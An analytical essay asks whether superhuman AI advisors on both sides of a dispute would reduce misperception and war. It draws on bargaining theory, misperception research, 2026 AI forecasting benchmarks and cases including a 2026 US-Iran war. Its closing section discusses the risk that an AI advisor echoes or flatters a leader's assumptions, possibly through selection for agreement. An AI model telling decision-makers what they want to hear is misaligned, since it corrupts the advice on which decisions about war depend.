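# Would Superhuman AI Advisors on Both Sides Reduce Misperception and Miscalculation Between Rival States?

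## Why costly wars need explaining, and what an advisor could change

Historians and political scientists trace many wars at least partly to leaders who misjudged an enemy's strength, intentions or will to fight. A superhuman advisor is an AI system that analyses and forecasts such matters better than the best human experts, while people still make the decisions. If only one state had such an advisor, it would have an advantage over its rivals. In the symmetric case, where two rivals have advisors of about equal quality, would they make fewer mistakes about each other, and would they then fight less?

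Suppose states A and B both claim a strait. B has moved troops to the coast, and A's president has until morning to decide whether to send the fleet. Each leader can consult an AI that has studied every intercept, budget, speech and satellite picture their government holds, and that gives well-founded odds on whether the other side will fight, who would win and how much each side would lose. No human staff could match it. Is war less likely than it would be if both leaders relied on ordinary staffs?

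Armed forces already use more modest systems. According to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026), NATO announced in August 2026 that its Maven Smart System, which headquarters use to follow events and speed up decisions, had reached full operational capability. Richards and Arrington's *The Machine Staff* (2026) describes how an AI system at Nellis Air Force Base developed courses of action in 2025, a standard job for military planners. A start-up, Anadyr Horizon, has software that simulates world leaders, with the stated aim of preventing wars; NDTV's *Ex-Harvard Professor Says His AI Can Predict The Next War* (2025) reported its founder's pitch. Whether better versions of such tools would prevent wars depends on why wars happen.

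### The bargaining range

A and B could agree to any division of the strait that a war might produce, without losing the lives and wealth that the war would destroy. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats why states fight anyway as the central puzzle. He argues that an explanation has to show what stopped the two sides from finding a deal they both preferred to war, not just that war looked attractive to some leader.

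Suppose the whole strait is worth 1 to either side, A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting, whoever wins. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A does better than war with any share above 0.5, and B does better if it keeps more than 0.3, which means A gets less than 0.7. So any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better than war for both. If A gets 0.6, each side gets 0.1 more than it could expect from fighting.

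The bargaining range is the set of peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to war. If p is A's chance of winning and a and b are the two sides' costs, the range runs from p − a to p + b. Its width is a + b for any p, so a lopsided balance of power doesn't cause war by itself. With costs of 0.1 each, if A's chance rose to 0.8, the range would move to between 0.7 and 0.9. B would get a worse deal, but both sides would still prefer a settlement in that range to war.

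War is more of a worry when its costs are low. If each side's cost falls to 0.02, the range of settlements that both prefer to war shrinks to between 0.58 and 0.62, which is harder for negotiators to hit. Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, notes that military AI could have this effect by keeping a state's own forces out of danger, though it could also widen the range by making each side better at hurting the other. Costs are also measured relative to the stakes, so when both governments care enormously about the prize, a and b are small even if the war would be bloody.

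The result rests on three assumptions. Both sides must accept that there is some true probability of victory, even if they disagree about what it is. Neither side can be so fond of risk that it prefers a coin toss for the whole strait to a certain half of it. And the prize must be divisible. Fearon argues that even when a prize looks indivisible, as a throne does, states can usually pay each other, as the United States did for Louisiana and Alaska, or link one dispute to another. He adds that when a prize is hard to divide, the cause is more often domestic politics than the prize itself.

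The example also treats each state as a single person who bears the costs of war. Real leaders often pass those costs to soldiers and taxpayers. A reader's comment on the forum post *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* gives the case of a dictator who goes to war to suppress dissent at home and may gain even from losing. His cost of war can be negative, so the range can close even when neither side is mistaken. Fearon thinks mechanisms of this kind are very important in practice, but he sets them aside to ask why states that do take the costs into account still fight.

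### How bargaining fails

With a range of acceptable deals on the table, A and B can still miss it in three ways.

One is an error of judgment, in which a side draws the wrong conclusion from facts it already has. Say B's generals have counted A's ships correctly but believe that their own sailors are braver, and so put B's chance of victory at 0.7 when it is really 0.4. B now expects 0.6 from a war and A expects 0.5, so no division of the strait satisfies both. This is mutual optimism, in which both sides expect to do well in the same war. Some mutual optimism is harmless, because the range disappears only when the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to at least 1.2 (1 plus the two costs). Here they add up to 1.3. An advisor could preserve peace by bringing the generals' estimate below 0.6, even if it remained too high.

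A misperception is a wrong belief about a rival's capabilities, intentions, situation or reactions. A miscalculation is a decision based on a wrong estimate of its consequences. The generals' belief about A's weakness is a misperception, and if B rejects a fair offer because of it, the rejection is a miscalculation. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) sorts errors by what leaders get wrong and uses "misperception" for both.

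Bargaining can also fail because of private information, which is what a state knows about its own strength or resolve and its rival does not. (Resolve is how much cost and risk a state will bear over a disputed issue.) Suppose B has secretly mined the strait, so that A's true chance of winning is only 0.3. A doesn't know this and demands a share of 0.65. B would be left with 0.35, but a war is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to it, so it fights. B doesn't reveal the mines because A would sweep them. A also couldn't trust a hint about mines, because B would drop the same hint if it had laid none. This incentive to misrepresent is central to Fearon's account.

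The remaining kind of failure is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. Suppose A will finish a huge naval base in three years and could then take the whole strait at little risk. Today A offers to settle permanently for 0.6. Both sides would prefer that settlement to war if it held, but B knows that nothing will bind A to it once the base is ready. B therefore expects three years of a decent deal and then nothing, which it values less than the 0.3 it would get from war now, so it attacks. This is a preventive war, begun for fear of being weaker later, and it happens even though neither side is wrong about the other or hiding anything. Robert Powell has since extended the logic to shifts of power in general.

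### What better analysis supplies

People who expect AI to calm relations between states often talk about "better information". That phrase can mean at least five things, only one of which a superhuman advisor is certain to supply.

The one certain benefit is better analysis of known facts, which a superhuman advisor would provide by definition. B's advisor would look at the same ship counts as the generals and put B's chance of winning at 0.4. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman said advanced AI could bring something like expert knowledge to fields that now rely on subjective judgement, including working out the intentions of other states and leaders. This benefit may be large. Fearon suspects that the difficulty of predicting how a war would go might explain more disagreements about relative power than military secrets do. He reasons that if secrets were the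 main cause, leaders who saw a rival stand firm should have lowered their estimates of their own chance of victory, and he knew of no clear case of this in any crisis.

Access to hidden facts is a separate matter. An advisor might infer the minefield from fuel purchases or odd night-time sailings, and a superhuman one would infer more than people can. But if B has been careful, there may be little to infer from. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* cites an encouraging study by Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke, which found that states with reconnaissance satellites were significantly less likely to be in high-casualty military disputes. However, satellites provide new facts, while an advisor mostly reasons about facts already in hand. The post concludes that prediction probably would not have the same effect, because states that still want a better bargain will look for new ways to be unpredictable.

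A state also needs its rival to believe it. Suppose B's advisor correctly concludes that B would fight over the strait, and B's president forwards the analysis to A. A may have no good reason to trust it. Jervis considers the extreme case in which leaders could listen in on a rival's private deliberations. That might cure their misperceptions, but a rival who knew of the access could use it to deceive, so the eavesdroppers would have no good reason to believe what they heard. The same difficulty applies to peaceful intentions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state on its way to a decisive advantage through powerful AI. The state may sincerely intend not to abuse that advantage, but only it knows whether it does, so it has to find a convincing signal if it wants to avoid a preventive attack. Shulman thinks AI could help, because AI systems could become more transparent than people,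 and states might be able to verify to one another how a given system works. That would be a real gain, but it would depend on access and inspection rather than on a cleverer advisor.

Good advice also doesn't give a state the power to bind itself. A's advisor could draft a superb treaty over the strait but could not make A's next president honor it. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* predicts that AI will make agreements cheaper to monitor and enforce, which would help where the obstacle is undetected cheating. In the naval-base story, though, B would see the cheating but by then could do nothing about it.

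The last factor is the leader's willingness to listen. Jervis observes that leaders often commit to a policy first and then find estimates of a rival's strength to support it. An advisor might reinforce this habit. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, sees a real risk that AI will repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them with the authority of objective analysis. Shulman is more hopeful, arguing that leaders want policies that work and can have their AIs built or audited by people they trust. Even a leader who accepts every estimate must still decide what is worth dying for and how much risk to take, which Lindsay counts among the judgments that AI cannot make.

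### The hopeful argument

With these distinctions in place, the case for expecting peace from symmetric advisors can be set out in premises.

1. Many wars come from error. Had the two sides judged each other correctly, they would have found a settlement inside the bargaining range.
2. Superhuman advisors would remove most of these errors.
3. Both rivals would have such advisors, so the errors would shrink on both sides.
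4. Therefore wars between such rivals would become rarer.

The conclusion follows only if nothing else changes for the worse, and each premise needs a test of its own.

For the first, the record offers some support. Jervis concludes that misperception "almost always accompanies" war, though he is careful to distinguish this from causing it. He also rejects the inference that every war must contain a blunder because somebody loses. In the strait example, B knows it will probably lose. But if A demands 0.75, an honest advisor would tell B that it is right to fight, because the 0.25 left to it is less than the 0.3 it expects from war.

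The second premise is most likely to hold for errors like that of B's generals, who had the facts but reasoned badly. It is much less likely to hold for the minefield. It also assumes that the advisors introduce no errors of their own. But *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) reports that a growing number of studies focus on the risks AI could add to relations between nuclear powers, including miscalculation by machines.

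The third premise, symmetry, requires both that the two states have equally good advisors and that each state knows this. If A has an excellent advisor and wrongly thinks that B's is poor, A may expect B to make a blunder that never comes, and a new misperception replaces an old one.

The argument depends on an unstated assumption that better assessments will reveal reasons for peace more often than reasons for war. In the naval-base example, though, a better assessment leads to war. B attacks because it can see three years ahead. With a less capable staff, it might have accepted the 0.6 deal and discovered its mistake too late to fight over it.

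## Kinds of misperception and which of them better analysis could correct

B's generals were wrong about who would win a war. Leaders also misjudge what a rival wants, what pressures it faces, which other countries would join a war and what their own moves will lead to. A superhuman advisor might correct some of these mistakes easily and others hardly at all, depending on what causes each one.

### What leaders get wrong

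The standard categories come mostly from two political scientists, Robert Jervis and Jack Levy. Jervis began publishing on misperception in the 1960s and set out his views at length in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Levy's *Misperception and the Causes of War* (1983) traced how particular errors can lead to war.

A state that underrates its rival's capabilities may become overconfident and start a war it expects to win. Levy cites a study of wars between states since 1816, which found that the side that started the war lost 30 to 35 percent of the time. That suggests a good deal of overconfidence, although some of those states may have known the odds and fought anyway. Overconfidence alone also isn't enough to cause a war, since the prize has to be worth fighting for.

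Overestimating or underestimating a rival's hostility can lead to war. If state A overestimates state B's hostility, it may build up its forces, B may respond in kind, and the two can end up in a spiral neither wanted. A may even attack preemptively, believing that B is about to strike. If A underestimates B's hostility, it may neglect its defenses or make concessions that only encourage B. Such misplaced trust occasionally wins over a hostile rival, but Levy thinks this is less common than a needless arms buildup provoking a peaceful rival.

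Threats fail when the state making them misjudges what its target cares about. According to Jervis's *Deterrence and Perception*, American officials in the 1960s worked hard to convince North Vietnam that they would fight a long and punishing war, but they had misjudged how much the North valued reunification. The North was willing to fight that war, so making the threat more believable could not solve the problem.

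Leaders can misread the pressures on a rival as well as its motives, but when the rival does something unwelcome, they usually conclude that they misread its motives. Jervis thought it worth investigating whether mistakes about those pressures are more common. If they are, AI advisors could help more, because grain stocks, debts and unrest in the army leave more evidence than a president's private wishes.

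Leaders also misjudge what third states will do. In July 1914 Germany hoped that Britain would stay neutral, and a hope like that contributes to overconfidence just as undercounting the enemy's divisions does. But Jervis warns against concluding that states are usually too optimistic about neutrals. Pessimistic estimates may have kept other states at peace, and scholars rarely study wars that were avoided.

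The last kind of misperception concerns the consequences of events, including a state's own acts. The United States said it was fighting in Vietnam mainly because defeat would lead to more Communist gains in the region and a loss of faith in American resolve. Jervis judges that neither happened. He thinks leaders often expect a small loss to set off a chain of others, and underrate how readily countries band together against a state that is gaining power.

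Some misperceptions prevent war. In *What Were They Thinking?*, a set of course notes, Van Evera points out that an insecure state may not start a war that it would start if it knew it was insecure. But he believes that misperceptions raise the risk of war more often than they lower it.

### How the errors arise

People tend to fit new evidence to what they already believe. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) illustrates this with an experiment by Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman that used playing cards with the colors reversed, such as black diamonds. Subjects took longer to recognize these than normal cards and sometimes mistook them for normal ones.

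Jervis doesn't regard this habit as simply irrational, since nobody could do science or run a foreign ministry if they dropped a theory whenever a fact didn't fit it. He notes that Churchill was right about Hitler but fitted each Nazi move to his existing beliefs just as Chamberlain did. Still, Jervis concludes that leaders are more often too closed to new evidence than too open to it.

Misperception is harder to correct when the evidence against it arrives gradually. If ten reports contradict a leader's view of a rival but come in one at a time, the leader can explain each of them away. The same ten reports are much harder to dismiss when they arrive together. An AI advisor could reread the entire file on the rival every morning as if all of it had just come in, which no human staff has time to do.

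A second habit is to assume that one's own peaceful aims are obvious. Jervis observes that leaders generally do this, especially when they have no wish to expand, even though they know that other governments are hard to read. So they rarely try to see their own actions as a rival would. He would have expected every government to have an office for reconstructing how its opponents see the world, but he found that hardly any made the effort. An AI advisor could reconstruct the rival's view before every decision.

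The same assumption can make a rival seem more hostile than it is. If A's president thinks everyone can see the fleet is defensive, B's decision to arm against it looks like aggression. Leaders also tend to see a rival as more unified than it is, so a collision caused by one reckless captain can look like a plan approved in the capital. Jervis's 1976 book devotes a chapter to this tendency.

Past experience distorts judgment too. A leader who lived through a war that followed appeasement may see the next Hitler in every ambitious neighbor. Jervis reports that the British opponents of appeasement were more likely than its supporters to have worked in foreign affairs. But he says people with such training, who rarely mistake an aggressor for a peaceful state, often make the opposite error.

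Finally, a signal that seems plain to the sender can mean something else to the receiver. During a dispute with Japan in 1907 and 1908, Theodore Roosevelt wanted Britain to restrain the Japanese, so he described the situation as very tense. British officials decided instead that Washington needed a warning.

To reduce misperception, Jervis suggested that leaders write down in advance what evidence would count against their theories, and keep people around them who argue for unpopular ones. He conceded that this would take resources and cause internal dissension. With AI, the resources needed would be trivial, since a government could assign a separate copy of its advisor to argue for each hypothesis. Jervis also thought that such advocates would work better if they believed what they were arguing, and it's unclear what the equivalent would be for an AI.

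### Four causes and how far analysis reaches

All these habits affect how people use the evidence they have. But a leader can reason perfectly and still be wrong because the evidence is missing or fake, or because the thing in question hasn't been decided yet. The table applies these categories to the dispute over the strait.

| Cause of the error | Example | What a superhuman advisor could do |
|---|---|---|
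| Faulty inference from available evidence | B's generals count A's ships correctly but overrate their own sailors | Correct most of it, if leaders listen |
| Missing evidence | A has no pictures of the water where B laid its mines | Infer something from indirect traces and say which missing fact is most worth collecting |
| Deliberate deception | B stages fake mine-laying to scare A off | Catch cruder fakes, while B's advisor helps to design better ones |
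| Events not yet settled | B's president has not decided whether to fight | Give sound odds, but no definite answer |

Hindsight makes it easy to overestimate how many historical errors belong in the first row, because the clues that pointed to the outcome stand out once it is known. Jervis argues that the evidence available at the time almost always allowed several readings, and that the wrong one sometimes had more support than the right one. He compares this to looking at a ball with one eye closed. A nearby golf ball and a more distant basketball can make the same image on the retina, and without other clues even a very clever observer can't tell which it is.

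The categories from the start of this section don't correspond one-to-one with these causes. An error about capabilities may come from bad reasoning about public numbers or from a secret weapon. Errors about intentions are more likely to come from deception, or from the rival not having made up its mind.

### How well AI forecasts political events in late 2026

Forecasting tournaments directly test how well AI reasons from available evidence. The organizers ask people and AI systems for the probability of various future events, then score the answers once the outcomes are known. Scoring many forecasts gets around a difficulty that Jervis raised. If a leader gives an event a nine-in-ten chance and it doesn't happen, the estimate may still have been right, and only a large number of cases can show whether such estimates are accurate.

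The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability given and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. But when events are rare, a forecaster can score well without knowing anything about individual cases. If 2% of the countries in a set of questions have a coup, a forecaster who says 2% every time will score about 0.02. For this reason, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests large language models (the type of AI behind chatbots) on 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket, compares them with a forecast based only on the base rate.

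The most cited comparison of AI and human forecasters is ForecastBench, which measures AI systems against superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Some of its questions come from data series, including one on armed conflict, and others from prediction markets and similar platforms. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) presented a system whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported the same result for several systems. The best of them, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' combined forecast (the median of their answers to each question) on the market questions, which no AI had done before.

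Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. The institute itself says that its statistical adjustment for the time gap grows less reliable every month, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

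Good Judgment also suspects AI systems of copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price, and the answers of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with it. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench as of August reliably beat the price, and the superforecasters' median also fell short. An advisor in a secret crisis could not rely on a market price, because any public market on the strait would reflect only what traders knew.

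The forecasting platform Metaculus recruits human forecasters afresh each season. In spring 2026, it compared the combined forecasts of ten professionals with those of the ten best AI bots on 99 questions, keeping the humans' answers hidden from the bots. The bots scored −1.25, where zero means the two teams did equally well. A year earlier, they had scored −20.03. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, a gap far too small to rule out luck. Individual people still took the top four places that summer and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

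One skeptic, de Neufville, argued that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he thinks they are close, though he also works with an AI forecasting company. In August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in another Metaculus tournament, the Metaculus Cup.

So AI is about as good as the best human forecasters on public questions that resolve within months. Typical questions in the spring tournament were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public, though the organizers also included questions on geopolitics and nuclear risk. None of these results shows an AI advisor far better than people.

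Moreover, A's president needs a conditional forecast of what B will do if A sends the fleet, compared with what it will do if A doesn't. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters, and a new test was being prepared.

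Even a good conditional forecast can mislead. If states mostly send fleets when they already expect the other side to back down, rivals will often back down after fleets appear, even if the fleets had no effect. Alexander describes an attempt to study this with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one move and see what difference it makes, which is impossible with a real crisis.

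An advisor also has to know how sure to be. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained models on 7,076 questions built from news events and tested them on 965 others, including political and geopolitical ones. The probabilities from the version rewarded for its Brier score differed from the actual frequencies by about six percentage points on average. Its Brier score was 0.165, better than the 0.204 it would have earned by always answering with the base rate of 28.5%. However, Flahavan notes in *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* that the AIA system needed a statistical correction because language models tend to hedge toward 50%.

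Good average calibration may also hide large errors about unprecedented events. According to Alexander, the top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, within the year, but it did. He says forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, so this error is hard to attribute to bad luck.

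### Would surprise survive a much stronger advisor?

Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2026) that AI will not end strategic surprise. He accepts that AI will improve planning and short-term political forecasting. His doubts are mostly about the evidence, because governments often can't collect what they need, rivals plant false material, and secrecy rules keep data apart. In a shorter essay, *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026), he adds that the same situation can develop in more than one way.

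One of Brenner's examples is from 1962, when the United States sent no U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days because officials disagreed about the dangers of the flights. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had placed no offensive missiles there, since it had never done anything like that before. Brenner thinks that a system trained only on historical data would tend to make the same mistake.

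Analysts lacked photographs, but they were also likely to miss other clues. Jervis notes that several ships bound for Cuba had unusually large hatches and were riding high in the water, which meant a bulky but light cargo, probably missiles. He thought that only someone who had set out to prove that the Soviets would take great risks was likely to notice. A superhuman advisor could have routinely checked every ship against that hypothesis. It couldn't have counted the missiles without a photograph, but it could have told the president that one flight would be more useful than another month of analysis.

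Present AI systems can fairly be criticized for relying on precedent, as the failed forecasts about AI progress suggest, although human experts made the same error. A much stronger system need not have this flaw. An analyst with no earlier case to go on could have worked out that the Soviet Union was behind in long-range missiles and that putting missiles in Cuba offered a quick way to catch up. The secrecy rules that limit what an AI advisor sees don't depend on how capable it is, and a government that wants its advisor to see everything can change them.

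Brenner expects that even an AI more powerful than any human brain would have quirks and biases, and so could still be surprised. That is probably true, but such an AI might be surprised less often than people are. His example is Israel's military intelligence chief, who was certain in 1973 that Egypt would not cross the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it meant to. The chief's mind was closed, and someone like that might not listen to an advisor even if the advisor was right.

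His point about deception is much harder to answer, especially when both states have superhuman advisors. Each advisor would be better than any human at spotting forged orders and staged movements, but also at making them. Brenner also cites a paradox named after the intelligence scholar Michael Handel. The riskier an attack looks, the less the victim expects it, and so the less risky it becomes. An attacker with a superhuman advisor could look for the move that the other side's advisor is most likely to rule out.

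Contingency also limits what any advisor can predict, however intelligent. Brenner compares political forecasting with weather forecasting, which keeps improving but is less reliable at longer ranges. Politics is harder to forecast, he says, because governments react to one another's moves, while the weather doesn't react to how people prepare for it. If B's president will decide in the morning and could go either way, no analysis can predict the decision tonight.

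But this kind of uncertainty may harm bargaining less than the others. Suppose that victory in the strait depends on a storm that nobody can predict, and that both advisors put A's chance at 0.6. Neither side knows who would win, but they agree on the odds, so both still prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war. A hidden minefield is more dangerous because it leads the two sides to estimate the odds differently. Agreeing on the odds helps less with events that start the fighting by themselves, such as a captain opening fire without orders.

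## Whether leaders would accept accurate advice

Suppose B's AI advisor correctly estimates B's chance of winning at 0.4, while the generals still estimate it at 0.7. B's president has seen both estimates, but has spent two years promising voters control of the whole strait, and only the generals' estimate is consistent with that promise.

A motivated bias is an error that someone holds on to because the truth would be painful or inconvenient. The habits in the previous section, such as fitting new reports to old beliefs, are different, because people fall into them even when they don't care what the answer is. Better analysis should correct many of those habits, but it may do little for B's president, who has a reason to find fault with any analysis that gives an unwelcome answer.

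### How a policy shapes the estimates

A sensible government would estimate its rival's strength before choosing a policy. Jervis thinks leaders often choose the policy first, and he describes how it can then distort their estimates.

A leader first decides that a piece of territory is worth a dispute. As the dispute goes on, the territory seems more valuable, because people exaggerate the worth of a goal to justify the effort they have put into it. Other politicians and the public take up the cause, so the leader would lose power at home as well as pride by backing down. The leader now sees the policy as necessary and finds it painful to admit that it can't work. So the leader comes to believe that their threats are credible and that the rival will give way, even if this means distorting the evidence about the rival.

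Jervis adds that the leader would not have taken this course if he had expected the rival to fight. The commitment often grows in small steps, without anyone carefully studying how the rival will react. An AI advisor would therefore help most before anyone has promised anything, because much of the damage is already done by the night of the crisis.

Despair can have a similar effect. Leaders who expect nothing from negotiations and think their military position is worsening may exaggerate their chance of winning now, because otherwise they would have to admit they have no good options.

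Motivated bias isn't necessary for war, since Japan's leaders attacked in 1941 even though their forecasts were fairly gloomy. The bias can even help prevent war. In a nuclear crisis, a leader who can't bear to choose between starting a war and waiting to be attacked may play down the danger of an attack and therefore not strike first. Jervis thinks this tendency could contribute to restraint. An advisor that repeatedly warned of the danger would weaken the tendency.

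### Prediction and judgment

Even an unbiased leader has to make judgments that a forecast can't supply. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) divides decisions into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information from what is available, which includes both where B's submarines are now and who would win a war next month. Judgment means deciding what matters and how much each outcome is worth. For example, an AI may diagnose diabetes correctly, but the treatment still depends partly on the particular patient's needs.

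They argue that easier prediction makes judgment more valuable, because more forecasts mean more occasions on which somebody has to decide what to do about them. They expect machines to do best where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics, and people to keep their advantage in strategy, where data are sparse and goals are hard to settle. But they were writing about the machine learning of 2020. A superhuman advisor would forecast better than people even from sparse data, so their point about data doesn't apply to it, though their point about goals still does.

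The losses from war in the strait example include a judgment of this kind. A's advisor can forecast that a war would kill 5,000 of A's sailors, but it can't discover that those deaths are as bad as losing a tenth of the strait, because that depends on what A's president cares about.

Suppose the president also regards any compromise as a humiliation, and values every partial settlement at 0.25 less than the share it gives A. War is still worth 0.5 to A, so a compromise now has to give A at least 0.75. B would rather fight than let A have more than 0.7. No compromise is better than war for both sides, even though every forecast on both sides is correct.

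The way a forecast is worded can also change a decision. Jervis draws on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Most people prefer a sure $10 to a 20% chance of $55, although the gamble is worth $11 on average. But they prefer a 20% chance of losing $55 to a sure loss of $10, although the gamble loses $11 on average. So a president who thinks of the strait as already A's may risk a war to avoid losing half of it, while one who thinks of it as B's may be glad to gain half, even if both accept the same odds. An advisor has to describe the options as gains or losses from some starting point, and its choice of starting point could change the decision even if all its numbers are right.

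### Israel in 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on October 6, 1973. Israeli military intelligence had watched Egyptian troops gather near the Suez Canal but thought they were there for an exercise. Its analysts reasoned that Egypt would not go to war until it had the weapons to strike Israel's airfields, a theory Israelis later called "the concept."

Jervis mentions that Israelis also believed at the time that Egypt feared an Israeli attack. He treats this as a rare exception to the rule that states fail to see how threatening they look. Such empathy would usually help, but here it offered an innocent explanation for Egypt's preparations. An AI advisor that reconstructed the rival's point of view every morning, as the previous section suggested, could make the same mistake if it settled on one reconstruction.

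In this case, the closed-minded person was the head of military intelligence, whose job was to warn everyone else. This is encouraging for AI advice because a superhuman advisor would have done much of his work better, and the prime minister could have consulted it directly.

Brenner gives an American example of the same problem. In 1941, senior officers refused to run a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought the scenario too improbable. An AI could run such a game overnight at almost no cost, but it would help only if leaders took the result seriously.

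### The United States and Iran in 2026

In 2026, the warnings reached top leaders. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28. Much depended on whether Iran's government would fall and whether Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about 20% of the world's oil.

The Washington Examiner's *John Ratcliffe and Tulsi Gabbard dance around whether Trump was properly briefed* quotes American intelligence agencies' published 2025 threat assessment, which stated that Iran could carry out strikes across the region and disrupt shipping through Hormuz. That statement did not forecast that Iran would do either. On March 18, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, told senators that the agencies had long thought Iran would probably hold the strait as leverage (ABC News, 2026). She would not reveal what she had told President Trump.

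No published assessment from before the war predicted what would happen to Iran's government, so the evidence on this comes from the press. *U.S. intel assessment* (Price and Jalonick, 2026) cites two people familiar with a classified February report by the National Intelligence Council. They said the council concluded that neither limited airstrikes nor a long campaign was likely to bring a new government to power, even if the current leaders died. Three people confirmed the findings to The Washington Post. Its story, which the Daily Herald ran as *Intel report warns large-scale war 'unlikely' to oust Iran's regime*, dates the report to about a week before the attack. The White House would not say whether Trump had seen the report.

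General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly told Trump in several briefings that officials had long expected Iran to close the Strait of Hormuz with mines, drones and missiles. According to a Wall Street Journal story carried by To Vima, Trump acknowledged the risk but told his team that Iran would probably capitulate before closing the strait, and that the military could handle it if Iran tried.

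After a war has gone badly, officials have a strong incentive to say they warned about it. Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026), citing the Journal, describes Gabbard warning Trump in the Oval Office, but that account appeared only after six months of fighting. The council's report is better evidence because newspapers described it within ten days of the first strikes, when the administration was still talking about a war of a few weeks.

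Trump also heard more optimistic advice. The Jerusalem Post's *Gabbard warned Donald Trump an Iran attack could close Hormuz* relays claims that Caine and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth repeatedly said they could manage any complications. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called the attack a rare opportunity. Vice President JD Vance reportedly wanted to try negotiating first.

The pessimists were right on both points. Shipping through the strait stopped within days. Iran's supreme leader died in the opening strikes, and senior clerics replaced him with his son, who is thought to be even more hard-line. Trump had said the war would end within six weeks. By late August, it had killed an estimated 3,000 Iranians and 18 American service members. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported on November 23 that the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than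 at first, and that talks had stalled despite a memorandum signed in June. Iran still claimed control of the strait.

It is unclear whether this was a failure of prediction or of judgment. The White House maintains that Trump understood the risks and was determined to remove the threat from Iran. If so, he may have accepted the forecasts and thought the goal was worth the risks, in which case a better forecaster would have changed nothing. But the reported belief that Iran would capitulate first is a prediction, and it conflicts with what the agencies reportedly thought.

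His optimism had some basis. American forces had captured Venezuela's president in a raid in January, and Iran had left the strait open after American strikes on its nuclear sites in 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *War games and warnings on Strait of Hormuz went unheeded by Trump* (2026), a New York Times report, explains why these precedents were misleading. In 2011, Iran dropped its threats to the strait after President Obama warned of a severe military response, which suggested that its leaders would not risk their survival over it. In 2026, the attack itself threatened their survival, so they had much less to lose.

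The same report shows that the experts had made a mistake too. Most analysts assumed that Iran would close the strait with mines, which would have stopped its own tankers as well. This supported the view of Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who said in June 2025 that closing it would be "economic suicide" for Iran. In fact Iran relied mainly on missiles and drones, which can spare some ships and hit others, and its own oil kept moving for weeks until the United States imposed a blockade. (Caine's reported briefings did mention drones, so the press accounts don't entirely agree about what the military expected.)

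Better analysis could have helped even with a reluctant leader. People who want to believe something still look for respectable reasons, and the assumption about mines provided one. An advisor that explained how Iran could choose which ships to stop would have removed that reason. It might not have changed Trump's mind, but it would have made the optimistic case harder to defend in discussion.

### Is an AI harder to ignore than an official?

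Human analysts may hesitate to contradict leaders because they could lose their jobs. In 2025, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard fired the acting head of the National Intelligence Council after the release of a memo that contradicted the administration's claims about Venezuelan immigrants. An AI advisor would have no career to protect, but the company that supplied it might lose its contract.

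Leaders could also consult an AI advisor in meetings that exclude human experts. The Journal reports that only a small group planned the Iran war, partly to prevent leaks, and that some senior officials responsible for the Middle East learned of the attack from the news. A secure AI system could have given that group much of the excluded officials' knowledge without adding another person who might leak the plans.

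A leader who distrusts his intelligence agencies might also trust an AI more than he trusts them. Trump has often dismissed intelligence findings as the work of a "deep state." That charge would be harder to make against a system that his own team had chosen and that had a long record of forecasts scored for accuracy.

However, leaders can avoid bad news by choosing which system to use. Yarhi-Milo worries that an AI will repeat a president's assumptions, which could happen even if nobody orders flattery. If aides try several versions and keep the one the president likes using, they may unintentionally select for agreement. A more capable system might be better at predicting what the president wants to hear, as well as at forecasting.

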